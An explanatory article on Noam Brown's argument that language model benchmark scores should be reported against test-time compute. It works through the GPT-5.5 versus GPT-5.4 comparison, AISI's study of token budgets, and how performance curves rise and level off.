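# Noam Brown's call to plot language model performance against test-time compute

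## What Brown proposed, and what test-time compute is

Noam Brown, a research scientist at OpenAI, published the essay *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute* on the social network X on 8 June 2026. He argues that a score on a benchmark, a standard set of questions or tasks that developers use to compare AI models, means little unless the reader knows how much computation the model used to get it. Brown wants developers to plot scores against that computation, measured in tokens, money or time, instead of reporting a single number as they tend to now.

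Model launch announcements usually report performance in a benchmark grid, a table that gives each model one score per benchmark. Brown's leading example is GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model that looked only slightly better than GPT-5.4 in such a table but much better when both were given the same number of tokens.

Brown makes three recommendations. Laboratories should publish performance curves, which show a model's score at each level of compute its testers allowed, or at least state the compute budget behind a score, which would take one extra column in a table. Benchmark organisers should record how much compute each model used or set a budget themselves. Developers should include test-time compute in their safety frameworks, because a test that uses little compute can miss a capability that a determined user could reach by paying for more. These frameworks are published policies that set out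 which dangerous capabilities developers test for and what they do when a model has them.

### Tokens, chains of thought, scaffolds

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, units that are often a word or part of one. It writes one token at a time, and each new token requires another pass through the network. Within one model, the token count is therefore a reasonable proxy for computation. Raschka writes in *The State of LLM Reasoning Model Inference* that a response twice as long needs twice the compute.

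Test-time compute, often called inference compute, is the computation a trained model uses while working on a task. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines it in nearly the same words. The other large expense is training compute, which a developer pays for before release. Test-time compute is needed again for every question, and whoever runs the model has some control over how much it uses.

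The first chatbots used little compute per answer. A ChatGPT query without reasoning cost less than a cent, according to *RL for LLMs* (Brown, 2026), the slides of a guest lecture at Stanford. Reasoning models can use more because they write a chain of thought before answering. In this text, made of ordinary tokens, a model can break a problem into steps, notice a mistake or switch to another approach. OpenAI trained its first reasoning model, o1, to do this by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. The company chose to show users only a summary of the chain of thought, so two answers that look equally long may have cost very different amounts.

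A scaffold is software around a model that gives it tools, memory, repeated attempts or several copies of itself. To repair a program, for example, the model writes a request to open a file, and the scaffold opens it and returns the contents. The model then writes requests to change the code and run a test, and the exchange may continue for hundreds of rounds. A trajectory is one complete run of a model on one task. The budget is the most tokens, money or time the model may use on that task, and a matched budget is the same limit for every model in a comparison.

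### Ways to spend more on one task

The simplest way to use more test-time compute is to let the model write a longer chain of thought. Another is to let it use tools over more steps, for example to run its code, read the error message and try a fix. Researchers call both serial compute because they lengthen a single trajectory. Each step can build on earlier ones but can't start until they finish, and Brown notes that this delay eventually becomes a bottleneck.

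Compute can also be used to run separate trajectories, which is called parallel compute. For example, the model may attempt the same task many times from scratch. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, known as pass@k, is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that solves a problem one time in ten has a pass@10 of about 65%.

That figure overstates the model's practical performance unless someone can identify the correct attempt. For mathematics problems with a definite answer, a common method is majority voting, which selects the most frequent answer. Brown's slides cite Minerva, a Google model whose score on a set of competition problems rose from 33.6% to 50.3% with majority voting, though the gains flattened out before 100 samples. For programming problems, candidate programs can be selected by testing them. When OpenAI entered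 a specially trained descendant of o1 under the rules of the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, the system generated many candidate programs for each problem and could submit 50. It scored 213 points when test cases and a learned scoring function helped choose the 50, compared with an average of 156 had they been chosen at random. With 10,000 submissions per problem, the model scored 362, above the gold-medal threshold, without any selection method. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the announcement of o1, reports all three scores. They come from the same model, but readers could mistake them for scores of different models if the submission limit were left out.

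Several copies of a model can also divide a task and exchange results, which researchers call a multi-agent system. In his slides, Brown presents this as a response to the waiting problem, alongside the older parallel methods of voting and picking the best of many attempts. Those older methods finish sooner than one long chain of thought but use compute less efficiently.

### From poker to o1

Brown came to the subject through poker. As a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University, he worked with the computer scientist Tuomas Sandholm on programs for heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, a two-player game in which players can bet any amount up to all their chips. Research groups entered their programs in an annual competition, which Brown says became a race to scale up the models.

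In 2015 the Carnegie Mellon program Claudico played 80,000 hands of poker against four leading professionals and lost by 9.1 big blinds per 100 hands. The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that open a hand. In this match it was $100 of play money (Crowe, 2015, *Humans Cruise to $732,713 Win Over Poker AI*), so Claudico lost about $9 a hand. In its press release, the university called the result a statistical tie (Spice and Watts, 2015, *Pros Rake In More Chips Than Computer Program During Poker Contest*). Doug Polk, one of the professionals, disagreed and said the humans had the edge.

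In January 2017, Claudico's successor, Libratus, finished $1,766,250 ahead of four professionals after 120,000 hands. Its developers described the margin as statistically significant in Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros*. The game has around 10^161 decision points, far too many to work out in advance. Libratus began with a precomputed plan for the whole game, detailed for the early betting and coarse for the rest. By the third betting round at the latest, it stopped following the plan, built a finer model of the rest of the hand and solved it in real time (Brown and Sandholm, 2017). It solved the remainder again whenever the opponent moved. Earlier programs also did some solving during play, but typically only once, when they reached the endgame, according to Sandholm's *Super-Human AI for Strategic Reasoning*.

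The two matches differ in too many ways to show how much of the win came from this search. Brown and Sandholm called their advances in live solving critical, and wrote that precomputed plans alone had not been enough for superhuman play. But Libratus also had a faster algorithm for computing its plan and a module that patched, each night, weaknesses the professionals had found during the day. Brown's lecture includes a cleaner comparison from Go. DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero was superhuman in its full form, but not with its search switched off.

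The poker work also showed that a program that searches during play can cost little to train. Libratus took about $100,000 of computing to train. Pluribus, which also searched during play and beat professionals at six-player poker in 2019, took under $150, according to Brown's thesis slides, *Equilibrium Finding for Large Adversarial Imperfect-Information Games*.

Brown then joined FAIR, Meta's AI research laboratory, where he helped build Cicero, a program that reached human-level play in the negotiation game Diplomacy. In a 2023 podcast with the AI company Imbue, he said that language-model researchers were focusing on larger models and longer training while "the inference cost is still fixed". He later joined OpenAI and shares credit for o1, according to Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*.

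On 12 September 2024, the day o1 came out, Brown posted that it thought for seconds and that OpenAI aimed for future versions to think for hours, days or even weeks. The post is reproduced in *o1* (2024), a fact sheet on the model. According to his 2026 Stanford slides, OpenAI's next reasoning model, o3, worked for minutes, its model that reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad worked for hours, and scaffolds now keep models working for days or weeks. Not every model can use that much time well. In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, Tillman (2026) distinguishes systems that improve only up to the largest amount of compute they used per task in training from systems that keep improving beyond it, and considers the second ability more recent.

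### How to read the o1 plot

The o1 announcement included two scatter plots of the model's accuracy on AIME, a qualifying exam for the US mathematical olympiad, one against training compute and the other against test-time compute. Both plots measured accuracy as pass@1, the share of problems solved with a single attempt, and showed compute on a logarithmic scale. Accuracy rose steadily with compute in both.

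On an ordinary axis each step to the right adds the same amount. On a logarithmic one each step multiplies by the same amount, so that 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 stand at equal distances. A straight line on such a plot has the form

accuracy = a + b × log₁₀(compute)

where b is the number of percentage points that a tenfold increase in compute buys. Take an invented model that scores 50% at $1 per problem and has a b of 10. It scores 60% at $10, 70% at $100 and 80% at $1,000. The line looks like even progress, but the first ten points cost $9 more per problem and the last ten cost $900 more. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI puzzle benchmark, read the o1 plot in just this way: exponentially more compute for a linear gain in accuracy. It had also felt the expense. Running o1 on 400 of its puzzles took 70 hours, against 30 minutes for GPT-4o, OpenAI's earlier model.

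The straight part of the curve can't continue forever, because no score exceeds 100%. Over a wide enough range the points form an S, which ends in a plateau where more compute adds almost nothing. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) describes how an improved model would look on this chart. If the whole curve moves to the left, the new model reaches each score with a constant fraction of the compute the old one needed. A steeper curve, or one that levels off at a higher score, is a bigger advance than a shift to the left. The paper also points out that OpenAI's plot had no numbers on its compute axis, so readers could see that more compute helped but not how much compute each point took.

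OpenAI did give sample counts elsewhere in the announcement. On the 2024 AIME, o1 averaged 74% with one sample per problem, 83% with a vote across 64 samples, and 93% with a learned scoring function ranking 1,000 samples. Using 64 times as many samples added nine points, and using roughly 16 times as many again added ten more, but the three figures do not lie on one curve because the selection method changed.

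The appendix has a less noticed example from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. With a single sample, o1 scored 77.3% and the early release o1-preview scored 73.3%. With voting over 64 samples, o1 scored 78.0% and o1-preview scored 78.3%, so which model ranked higher depended on the number of samples.

### The argument before June 2026

Forethought emphasized the same complaint in January 2025, before Brown's essay, about the results of OpenAI's o3 on ARC-AGI. The chart of those results had a logarithmic cost axis and showed o3 well above o1 and some way to the right, a gap that represented over 1,000 times as much compute for the most expensive o3 setting as for the cheapest o1 setting. That o3 setting cost around $3,000 per puzzle, and an untrained person would solve one for $3. Nobody had tested the two models at the same cost, so the chart was weak evidence that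 o3 was better at all. Forethought asked laboratories to plot old and new models over ranges of compute that at least overlap, which is close to Brown's first recommendation.

Brown had been making the case for some weeks before he published. He gave a half-hour talk on 26 April 2026 at a workshop of ICLR, a machine-learning conference, listed in the programme as *The Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute* (Brown, 2026). In the Stanford lecture he showed slides on GPT-5.5 and told students that score against compute or time "is the right way to eval". Liu, in notes on that lecture titled *Appendix B. Guest Lecture*, writes that a fixed score leaves out the budget used to achieve it.

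In a May interview for ARC Prize, available as The Transcript Desk's *A Single Number Doesn’t Make Sense Anymore*, Brown said that reporting one number per benchmark became doubtful when people discovered that just prompting a model to write out its reasoning improved its answers. With reasoning models, he said, the practice was clearly wrong. He thought laboratories continued it out of habit, because people expect a single number. He credited ARC Prize with moving early to charts with cost or compute on the horizontal axis.

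After the essay appeared, Brown discussed it on a podcast, No Priors' *Why Traditional Benchmarks Fail Modern AI Models* (2026), and in a talk at ICML, another of the field's main conferences. The abstract of the talk, *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, adds that the problem is urgent because longer chains of thought, scaffolds and multi-agent methods all raise performance as compute grows, so a single number leaves out more about a capable model than it did about a weak one.

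## GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 at equal token budgets

Brown's main example compares GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.5, two OpenAI models released about seven weeks apart. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) is dated 5 March, and GPT-5.5 followed on 23 April. Newer OpenAI models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, have since superseded both.

### The launch scores and the first reaction

The table shows some of the scores from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026). OpenAI tested GPT-5.4 Pro, a more expensive version of GPT-5.4, on only some of the benchmarks.

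| Benchmark | Tasks | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Command-line work | 82.7% | 75.1% | – |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Fixing reported faults in real software | 58.6% | 57.7% | – |
| GDPval | Professional work from 44 occupations | 84.9% | 83.0% | 82.0% |
| BrowseComp | Finding obscure facts on the web | 84.4% | 82.7% | 89.3% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | 35.4% | 27.1% | 38.0% |
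| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Expert questions in many subjects | 52.2% | 52.1% | 58.7% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract visual puzzles | 85.0% | 73.3% | 83.3% |
| CyberGym | Reproducing known software flaws | 81.8% | 79.0% | – |
| Internal capture-the-flag set | Hacking exercises | 88.1% | 83.7% | – |

OpenAI opened the announcement with a grid of nine benchmarks. GPT-5.5 beat GPT-5.4 on all nine, but its median lead was only 3.7 percentage points. Further down the page, GPT-5.5 led by 11.7 points on ARC-AGI-2 and scored 74.0% to GPT-5.4's 36.6% on a test of finding passages in texts of 512,000 to a million tokens. Brown's description of a model that looked only slightly better fits most of OpenAI's results.

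Brown told No Priors that he wrote the essay because of the reaction to this grid. People saw gains of a few points and doubted that GPT-5.5 was a substantially better model. He said the doubts lasted only a few hours, until people had tried it.

Published reactions from the first days were more varied. Kan, Nanos and Kruse (2026), in *The Coding Assistant Breakdown*, wrote a day after the launch that GPT-5.5 was "materially better at some tasks than all other models". They had been testing it for some weeks in early access. Almost all their engineers had previously used Anthropic's Claude for coding, and most now switched between the two. But one engineer found GPT-5.5 too cautious about changing code, which saved tokens but reduced correctness.

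GPT-5.5 did less well on Arena, a site where people choose between two anonymous answers. *GPT-5.5 Outperforms, Hallucinates* reports that it ranked seventh for text and ninth for web development on 27 April. Those rankings compare it with other companies' models, so they provide little evidence about its lead over GPT-5.4.

### Why the same setting is not the same budget

Brown attributes the small gaps to unequal amounts of thinking in OpenAI's grid. GPT-5.5 has five levels of reasoning effort, from none to "xhigh", and OpenAI ran both models at xhigh. But the setting doesn't fix how many tokens a model writes, and Brown said that GPT-5.4 at its maximum thinks for a lot longer than GPT-5.5. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the new leading AI model* (2026) that GPT-5.5 at xhigh used about 40% fewer output tokens than GPT-5.4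 across its own set of ten benchmarks.

If a model's score never falls when it gets more tokens, cutting GPT-5.4 down to GPT-5.5's token count cannot raise its score, so the gap at a matched budget is at least as large as the gap in the grid. How much larger depends on the slope of GPT-5.4's performance curve. A 40% cut is about 0.22 of a tenfold step on a logarithmic axis. If GPT-5.4 gains 10 points per tenfold increase in tokens, the cut lowers its score by 2.2 points. To widen the gap by 10 points, its curve would have to rise by 45 points per tenfold increase. Brown is right about the direction of the change, but a dramatic change requires either a very steep curve or a difference in tokens well beyond 40%.

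### The two cybersecurity charts

Brown's essay sets two charts from different cybersecurity evaluations side by side, one showing the models' scores at maximum settings and the other showing their scores at equal token budgets. The maximum-setting scores probably come from OpenAI's launch page, where GPT-5.5 led by 2.8 points on CyberGym and by 4.4 points on a set of capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to break into a program or server and retrieve a hidden string.

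The matched-budget chart is probably AISI's. The institute built a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network, which it estimates would take an expert 20 hours, and gave each model up to 100 million tokens per run. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* describes the institute's chart of steps completed against tokens and notes that the network had no active defences. GPT-5.4 never completed the whole attack. In the GPT-5.5 system card, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 completed it in one of ten runs. A week later, AISI reported two of ten for GPT-5.5 and three of ten for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026).

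AISI also tested the models on shorter hacking tasks, with a limit of 50 million tokens per attempt. According to the system card, GPT-5.5 solved 66.7% of the expert-level tasks in one attempt (pass@1) and 90.5% within five (pass@5), compared with 52.4% and 71.4% for GPT-5.4. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports a later AISI figure of 71.4% for GPT-5.5's average pass rate. If that is also a single-attempt score, GPT-5.5's success rate with one attempt equals GPT-5.4's with five.

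GPT-5.5's lead is therefore 3 to 4 points on OpenAI's two tests and 14 to 19 points on AISI's expert tasks. The matched budget may not explain the difference, because the tasks also changed. GPT-5.4 already scored around 80% on OpenAI's tests, so GPT-5.5 had less room to improve there.

One of OpenAI's own tests showed a gap as large as the one AISI found, but the system card gives no token limit for that test. OpenAI gave each model 16 tries at each of 15 simulated network attacks and counted an attack as passed if any try succeeded. GPT-5.5 passed 14 and GPT-5.4 passed 11, a difference of 20 percentage points. OpenAI attributes the higher pass rate to GPT-5.5's persistence, which is different from using tokens efficiently.

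AISI's samples are also small. Its pass@5 percentages and margins of error are consistent with a set of 21 expert tasks, of which GPT-5.5 solved 19 and GPT-5.4 solved 15. Even if GPT-5.5 solved the same 15 and four more, chance could explain the result. When two equally able models get different results on four tasks, the same model solves all four one time in eight. A broader measure suggests a real but moderate improvement. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* combines many cyber benchmarks into one index, on which GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead of the trend since early 2025 and Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead.

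### Tokens and dollars on a single evaluation

A fairer test of Brown's claim would measure both gaps in the same evaluation. Artificial Analysis comes close to this by running GPT-5.5 at all five effort levels on its Intelligence Index, a weighted average of ten benchmarks. Its results are in dollars, so this section covers prices before the results.

OpenAI charges $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens for GPT-5.5, twice the GPT-5.4 prices of $2.50 and $15 listed in *Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents* (2026). GPT-5.5 is therefore cheaper on a given task only if it uses less than half as many tokens. At xhigh it uses 40% fewer, so it costs 20% more, which matches what Artificial Analysis found. It still takes less time, because OpenAI serves both models at the same speed per token.

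GPT-5.5 scored 60 on the index at xhigh. OpenAI's previous best model, presumably GPT-5.4, scored 57, as did Anthropic's and Google's best models, so GPT-5.5 leads by three points at maximum settings.

GPT-5.5 at medium effort also scored 57, and running the whole index at that setting cost about $1,200. Artificial Analysis's other comparisons imply that GPT-5.4 at xhigh cost roughly $2,800. (Claude Opus 4.7 cost $4,800, GPT-5.5 at xhigh cost 30% less than that, and GPT-5.4 cost about a sixth less than GPT-5.5 at xhigh.) So GPT-5.5 could match GPT-5.4's best score for less than half the money. Since its tokens cost twice as much each, it used only about a fifth as many, assuming a similar mix of input and output.

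The gap in points is much less striking. Going from medium to xhigh, GPT-5.5 gained three points for about 2.8 times the cost, or roughly 6.7 points per tenfold increase. If GPT-5.4's curve has the same slope, cutting its tokens by 40% lowers its score by about 1.5 points, and its deficit grows from 3 points to about 4.5. With a slope twice as steep, the deficit would be 6. At equal dollars, GPT-5.5 would lead by about 2.5 points. These are rough estimates, because the index scores are whole numbers and the slope for GPT-5.4 is an assumption. But they show how both of Brown's descriptions can be true of the same pair of models, since on a curve this flat a lead of a few points is equivalent to a fivefold saving in tokens.

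The difference is larger on long cyber tasks. The security company Irregular worked with OpenAI to test GPT-5.5. In *Assessing GPT-5.5 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, Irregular reports that the model solved more scenarios than GPT-5.4 on CyScenarioBench, a set of multi-stage attacks, and at a lower cost per success. According to the system card, GPT-5.5's average success rate was 26%, compared with 9% for GPT-5.4, and the cost per success fell by a factor of 2.7.

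Cost per success is roughly the cost of an attempt divided by the success rate. GPT-5.5 succeeded 2.9 times as often as GPT-5.4, so the cost of an attempt must have stayed about the same. Because GPT-5.5 has a higher price per token, it therefore used about half as many tokens per attempt. These estimates are approximate because Irregular averaged over challenges of different difficulty. Still, this is the best evidence that GPT-5.5's advantage holds despite its higher price, and it comes from the kind of long task Brown had in mind.

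Neither source gives complete curves for both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) describes a suitable experiment at AISI, but its only OpenAI models were GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The researchers gave six models the same scaffold and the same token limit on each benchmark, between 5 and 30 million per trajectory, and recorded how scores rose as the models used more tokens. Newer models usually did better at large budgets, solving harder tasks and solving them more reliably. This makes Brown's account of GPT-5.5 more plausible but doesn't test it.

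### Fewer tokens or higher scores

Artificial Analysis's results are good evidence that GPT-5.5 reaches GPT-5.4's scores with fewer tokens. It is harder to tell from a comparison at xhigh whether GPT-5.5 also reaches scores that GPT-5.4 can't reach at any budget tested, because GPT-5.4 can use more compute than it does at xhigh.

GPT-5.4 Pro gives some idea of how GPT-5.4 performs beyond that setting. According to *GPT-5.5 Outperforms, Hallucinates*, GPT-5.5 Pro is the same model as GPT-5.5 but processes reasoning tokens in parallel. If OpenAI built GPT-5.4 Pro the same way, its scores show what GPT-5.4 can do with more compute. GPT-5.4 Pro beats standard GPT-5.5 on seven of the twelve benchmarks for which OpenAI's launch page lists scores for both, including BrowseComp, Humanity's Last Exam and the hardest tier of FrontierMath. On ARC-AGI-2, where GPT-5.5 made one of its largest gains, it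 leads standard GPT-5.4 by 11.7 points but GPT-5.4 Pro by only 1.7.

On most of these benchmarks, GPT-5.4 could also reach GPT-5.5's scores, but at a much higher cost. GPT-5.4 Pro costs $30 per million input tokens and $180 per million output tokens, as Kan and colleagues note, which is six times the price of standard GPT-5.5.

OpenAI's launch tables include no Pro scores for coding or cybersecurity. The case that GPT-5.5 can solve problems GPT-5.4 can't solve at any budget is strongest in cybersecurity. In Irregular's tests of individual hacking skills, GPT-5.5 solved every challenge, including three that GPT-5.4 had not. It also finished AISI's 32-step attack, which GPT-5.4 never did under the same token limit. But McFadyen and colleagues, who reuse AISI's data, count only five runs per model on that attack, and a model that succeeds one time in five would fail all five runs about a third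 of the time. AISI also found that performance was still improving at 100 million tokens, so GPT-5.4 might have finished the attack with a larger budget.

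## Does performance stop rising as compute grows?

Benchmark organisers could avoid performance curves by letting each model run until more compute no longer helps, then reporting its final score. Results tables could still show one number per model, and no model would lose points because of a tight compute limit. Brown replies that capable models keep improving for so long that testers can't reach the plateau. Whether he is right depends on how far the curves rise and how much it costs to follow them.

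### The AISI experiment

The most direct evidence comes from the AISI experiment that McFadyen and colleagues published in June 2026. They tested three OpenAI models (GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4) and three Anthropic models (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) on five benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks (Terminal-Bench 2.0, SWE-Bench Pro, FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam) also appear in OpenAI's launch table for GPT-5.5. The fifth was the hard subset of HealthBench, in which models answer medical questions and another model grades the answers against checklists written by physicians.

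The researchers also reused AISI's results on two cybersecurity tests. Ten models had attempted a suite of 71 capture-the-flag tasks, and five had attempted the 32-step network attack, which AISI calls The Last Ones.

The main experiment limited each trajectory to 5 million tokens on Humanity's Last Exam, 30 million on SWE-Bench Pro and 10 million on the other three benchmarks. These limits, and the limits of 50 million and 100 million tokens in the two cyber tests, include both the tokens a model reads and those it writes.

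Runs this long don't fit in a model's context window, so when the text passed 130,000 tokens, the scaffold replaced the earlier part with a summary the model wrote. A model could submit up to 999 answers per trajectory, but the scaffold ended the run if three or more submissions in a row amounted to the same answer.

Each model attempted every task five times in each of two conditions. In one, the scaffold showed the model whether its submission was correct. In the other, the scaffold confirmed only that it had saved the model's answer.

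### How much the usual budgets leave out

McFadyen and colleagues compared the scores at their own limits with the scores at the budgets testers usually allow. They found published token limits for three benchmarks. Terminal-Bench limits time and SWE-Bench Pro limits the number of steps, so for these two they counted how many tokens their own runs had used when those limits would have applied. The counts ranged from 0.9 to 7.3 million tokens for Terminal-Bench and from 0.5 to 16 million for SWE-Bench Pro. The researchers used the upper end of each range as the baseline for measuring the gain.

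The last column below divides each gain by the number of tenfold increases between the two budgets.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Tested budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 6.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 9.2 |
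| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 |

On the first two benchmarks, the spread is nearly as large as the gain, so some models must have gained very little and others perhaps 20 points. The FrontierMath result also rests on only 12 problems, so each is worth 8.3 points and the average gain is less than one and a half problems. The newer models may also have seen some of these public problems in training.

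Terminal-Bench scores rose only a little because the tested budget was just 37% larger than the usual one. Over that range, they rose almost as steeply as scores on FrontierMath. HealthBench scores, however, hardly moved even when the researchers multiplied the budget by 625.

### Where the curves level off

To decide whether a curve had reached a plateau, McFadyen and colleagues looked at the last doubling of the budget:

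slope at the limit = (score at the limit − score at half the limit) / log₁₀(2)

The slope is the gain from the last doubling of tokens, converted into points per tenfold increase. The researchers counted a curve as flat if its slope was below one point, which means the last doubling added less than 0.3 points.

By this measure, all ten models were still improving on the capture-the-flag tasks at 50 million tokens, and all six were still improving on Terminal-Bench at 10 million. On the network attack, three of five models were still improving at 100 million. The oldest model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had levelled off at a low level of performance. The newest, Claude Mythos Preview, had also levelled off, but it completed a high share of the steps and had less left to gain.

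The other benchmarks give Brown less support. On Humanity's Last Exam, five of the six models levelled off between 64,000 and 5 million tokens without feedback. SWE-Bench Pro showed no clear pattern. On HealthBench, all six levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. FrontierMath comes closest to supporting Brown's claim that compute matters more for more capable models, because the two oldest models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off earlier than most of the later ones.

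A curve needs very few successes in the second half of the budget to count as still rising. Two were enough on the capture-the-flag tasks, where each model made 355 attempts, and one was enough on FrontierMath, where each model made 60 attempts in each condition. The measure can therefore show that a model has not completely stopped improving, but not that another tenfold increase in the budget would help much.

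The flat curves also call for caution, because most runs ended long before the model had used its budget. Without feedback, the rule against repeated answers ended every HealthBench run, 98% of runs on Humanity's Last Exam, 94% on FrontierMath and 92% on SWE-Bench Pro. Terminal-Bench was the only benchmark where a large share of runs, about a third, ran out of tokens. On the others, the plateau is mostly the point where a model produced no new answer in this scaffold. A different scaffold might have prompted it to try something else, so McFadyen and colleagues describe their results as a lower bound.

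### Why these curves cannot fall

The study credits a trajectory with its best submission. In symbols, the contribution of trajectory i to the curve at t tokens is

Sᵢ(t) = sᵢ if κᵢ ≤ t, and 0 otherwise

where sᵢ is the best score the trajectory ever reaches and κᵢ is the number of tokens it had used when it first got there. The curve is the average of these contributions. If a model finds the right answer after 100,000 tokens and replaces it with a wrong one after a million, its score on the curve stays up. Extra compute can therefore look useless in this study but never harmful.

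A user usually gets one answer, so the researchers rescored the runs without feedback, counting only the first submission or only the last. Both rules lowered the results on most benchmarks. HealthBench scores fell most, because models reached a good answer and then moved away from it. SWE-Bench Pro scores did not drop, because models that found a correct fix kept it. In a small trial, having another language model choose among the submissions recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks.

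Crediting the best submission also affects how to interpret the gain on Humanity's Last Exam. Models had no tools on that benchmark and could use at most 16,000 reasoning tokens each time the scaffold called them, so most had probably given a first answer well before the usual 64,000-token limit. Later gains probably came from further guesses. In the runs without feedback, the best submission beat the first by 9.3 points, which is consistent with the 8.3-point gain beyond 64,000 tokens coming from extra guesses. Someone who asks a single question won't benefit from those guesses unless they can tell which one is right.

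### What newer models do with more tokens

A newer model can score higher because it solves tasks the older one never solved, because it succeeds more often on the same tasks, or because it needs fewer tokens and so finishes within the limit. McFadyen and colleagues measured the three effects separately:

- Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two independent trajectories, which rules out a single lucky run.
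- Reliability is the share of trajectories that succeed on the tasks within a model's reach.
- Efficiency is the number of output tokens a model needs to solve those tasks.

They estimated how each changes with a model's release date. The table converts their estimates into the change from the oldest model to the newest on a task of average difficulty. It leaves out the network attack, which is only one task.

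| Benchmark | Reach (points) | Reliability (points) | Tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | +63 | +61 | No clear change |
| Capture-the-flag tasks | +49 | +22 | 75% fewer |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | +25 | +15 | 33% fewer |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +19 | +22 | No clear change |
| HealthBench | +10 | No clear change | 49% fewer |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +4 | +10 | 19% fewer |

Newer models could solve more tasks on every benchmark, and on FrontierMath, Terminal-Bench and the capture-the-flag tasks, most of the additional tasks were hard. They were also more reliable on every benchmark except HealthBench. Reductions in token use were less consistent. Even the large reduction on the capture-the-flag tasks shrinks to about 60% among tasks that every model could solve.

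This differs from the comparison of GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.4 on Artificial Analysis's index, where GPT-5.5's clearest advantage was that it used fewer tokens. If newer models only saved tokens, a generous benchmark limit would shrink their lead by letting older models catch up. A generous limit preserves or widens the lead where newer models can solve harder tasks. On the capture-the-flag tasks, FrontierMath and Terminal-Bench, newer models also gained more from each tenfold increase in compute once they had begun to succeed. On the other three benchmarks, the size of that gain had little to do with a model's age.

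Newer models do better on average, but AISI's companion post, *More compute, more capability*, notes that they do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the suite.

### Longer tasks need larger budgets

Models solved about 8% of the tasks in AISI's cyber suite only when they had 10 million tokens or more, and some tasks took up to 50 million. To explain why, AISI compared the tokens a task needs with the time it would take a skilled human. The researchers used 78 cyber tasks of their own and 211 software tasks from METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI models can complete. For each task they took the cheapest successful run by any model. The relationship is roughly a power law:

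tokens needed ≈ c × (human time)^α, with α between 0.7 and 1.0

where c is a constant. A task that takes a human twice as long therefore needs 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens. AISI illustrates this with thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour-long one and billions for a week of work. Those round numbers climb faster than the formula allows, since a 40-hour week should need at most 40 times as many tokens as an hour. But the direction is clear, and it means that a fixed limit cuts off the longest tasks first. No model completed The Last Ones, the 20-hour network attack, with a budget below 30 million tokens.

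The limit therefore affects estimates of a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate (80% in AISI's estimates). When AISI raised the budget per cyber task from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the estimated horizon of the best models rose from about 2 hours to 14 hours. The trend across the past year's models also became about 60% steeper. Using the smaller budget, AISI had earlier estimated that cyber time horizons double every 4.7 months. If that trend were 60% steeper, they would double every 2.9 months.

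The token budget was not the only limit on the models' performance. If it had been, the power law implies that 20 times the budget would have allowed tasks at least 20 times as long, but the horizon grew only sevenfold. The comparison is rough because the power law describes the success that used the fewest tokens on each task, while the horizon requires an 80% success rate. Still, it suggests that the remaining tasks were also beyond the models' skill or too hard for them to solve reliably.

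The Alignment Forum post *Distinguish between inference scaling and larger tasks use* argues that much of this growth is not inference scaling in the usual sense. A bigger job takes a human more hours and a model more tokens, and up to a certain task length the model's cost stays a constant fraction of the human's. Beyond that length, which is greater for more capable models, the model needs more and more compute for each improvement. On this account, every model's performance plateaus, but the point at which it does so depends on the length of the tasks, and a benchmark of short questions will reach it early.

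### Two estimates of the gain on software tasks

One of AISI's numbers seems to contradict the small gains that McFadyen and colleagues found on software benchmarks. According to the post, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro by about 25%, whereas the paper gives gains of 1.3 and 0.3 points.

The paper's comparison starts at the upper end of each benchmark's usual range, 7.3 million tokens for Terminal-Bench and 16 million for SWE-Bench Pro, by which point the models had already made most of their progress. The post's comparison starts at 1 million tokens, near the lower end of both ranges.

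The 25% is also probably a relative increase. On FrontierMath the models averaged 62.5% at the limit after gaining 11.7 points. That is a 23% relative increase, close to the 22% or so that the post gives for mathematics and academic questions. Scores on the two software benchmarks ended at around 66%, so a 25% relative increase would mean they started at around 53% and rose by 13 points.

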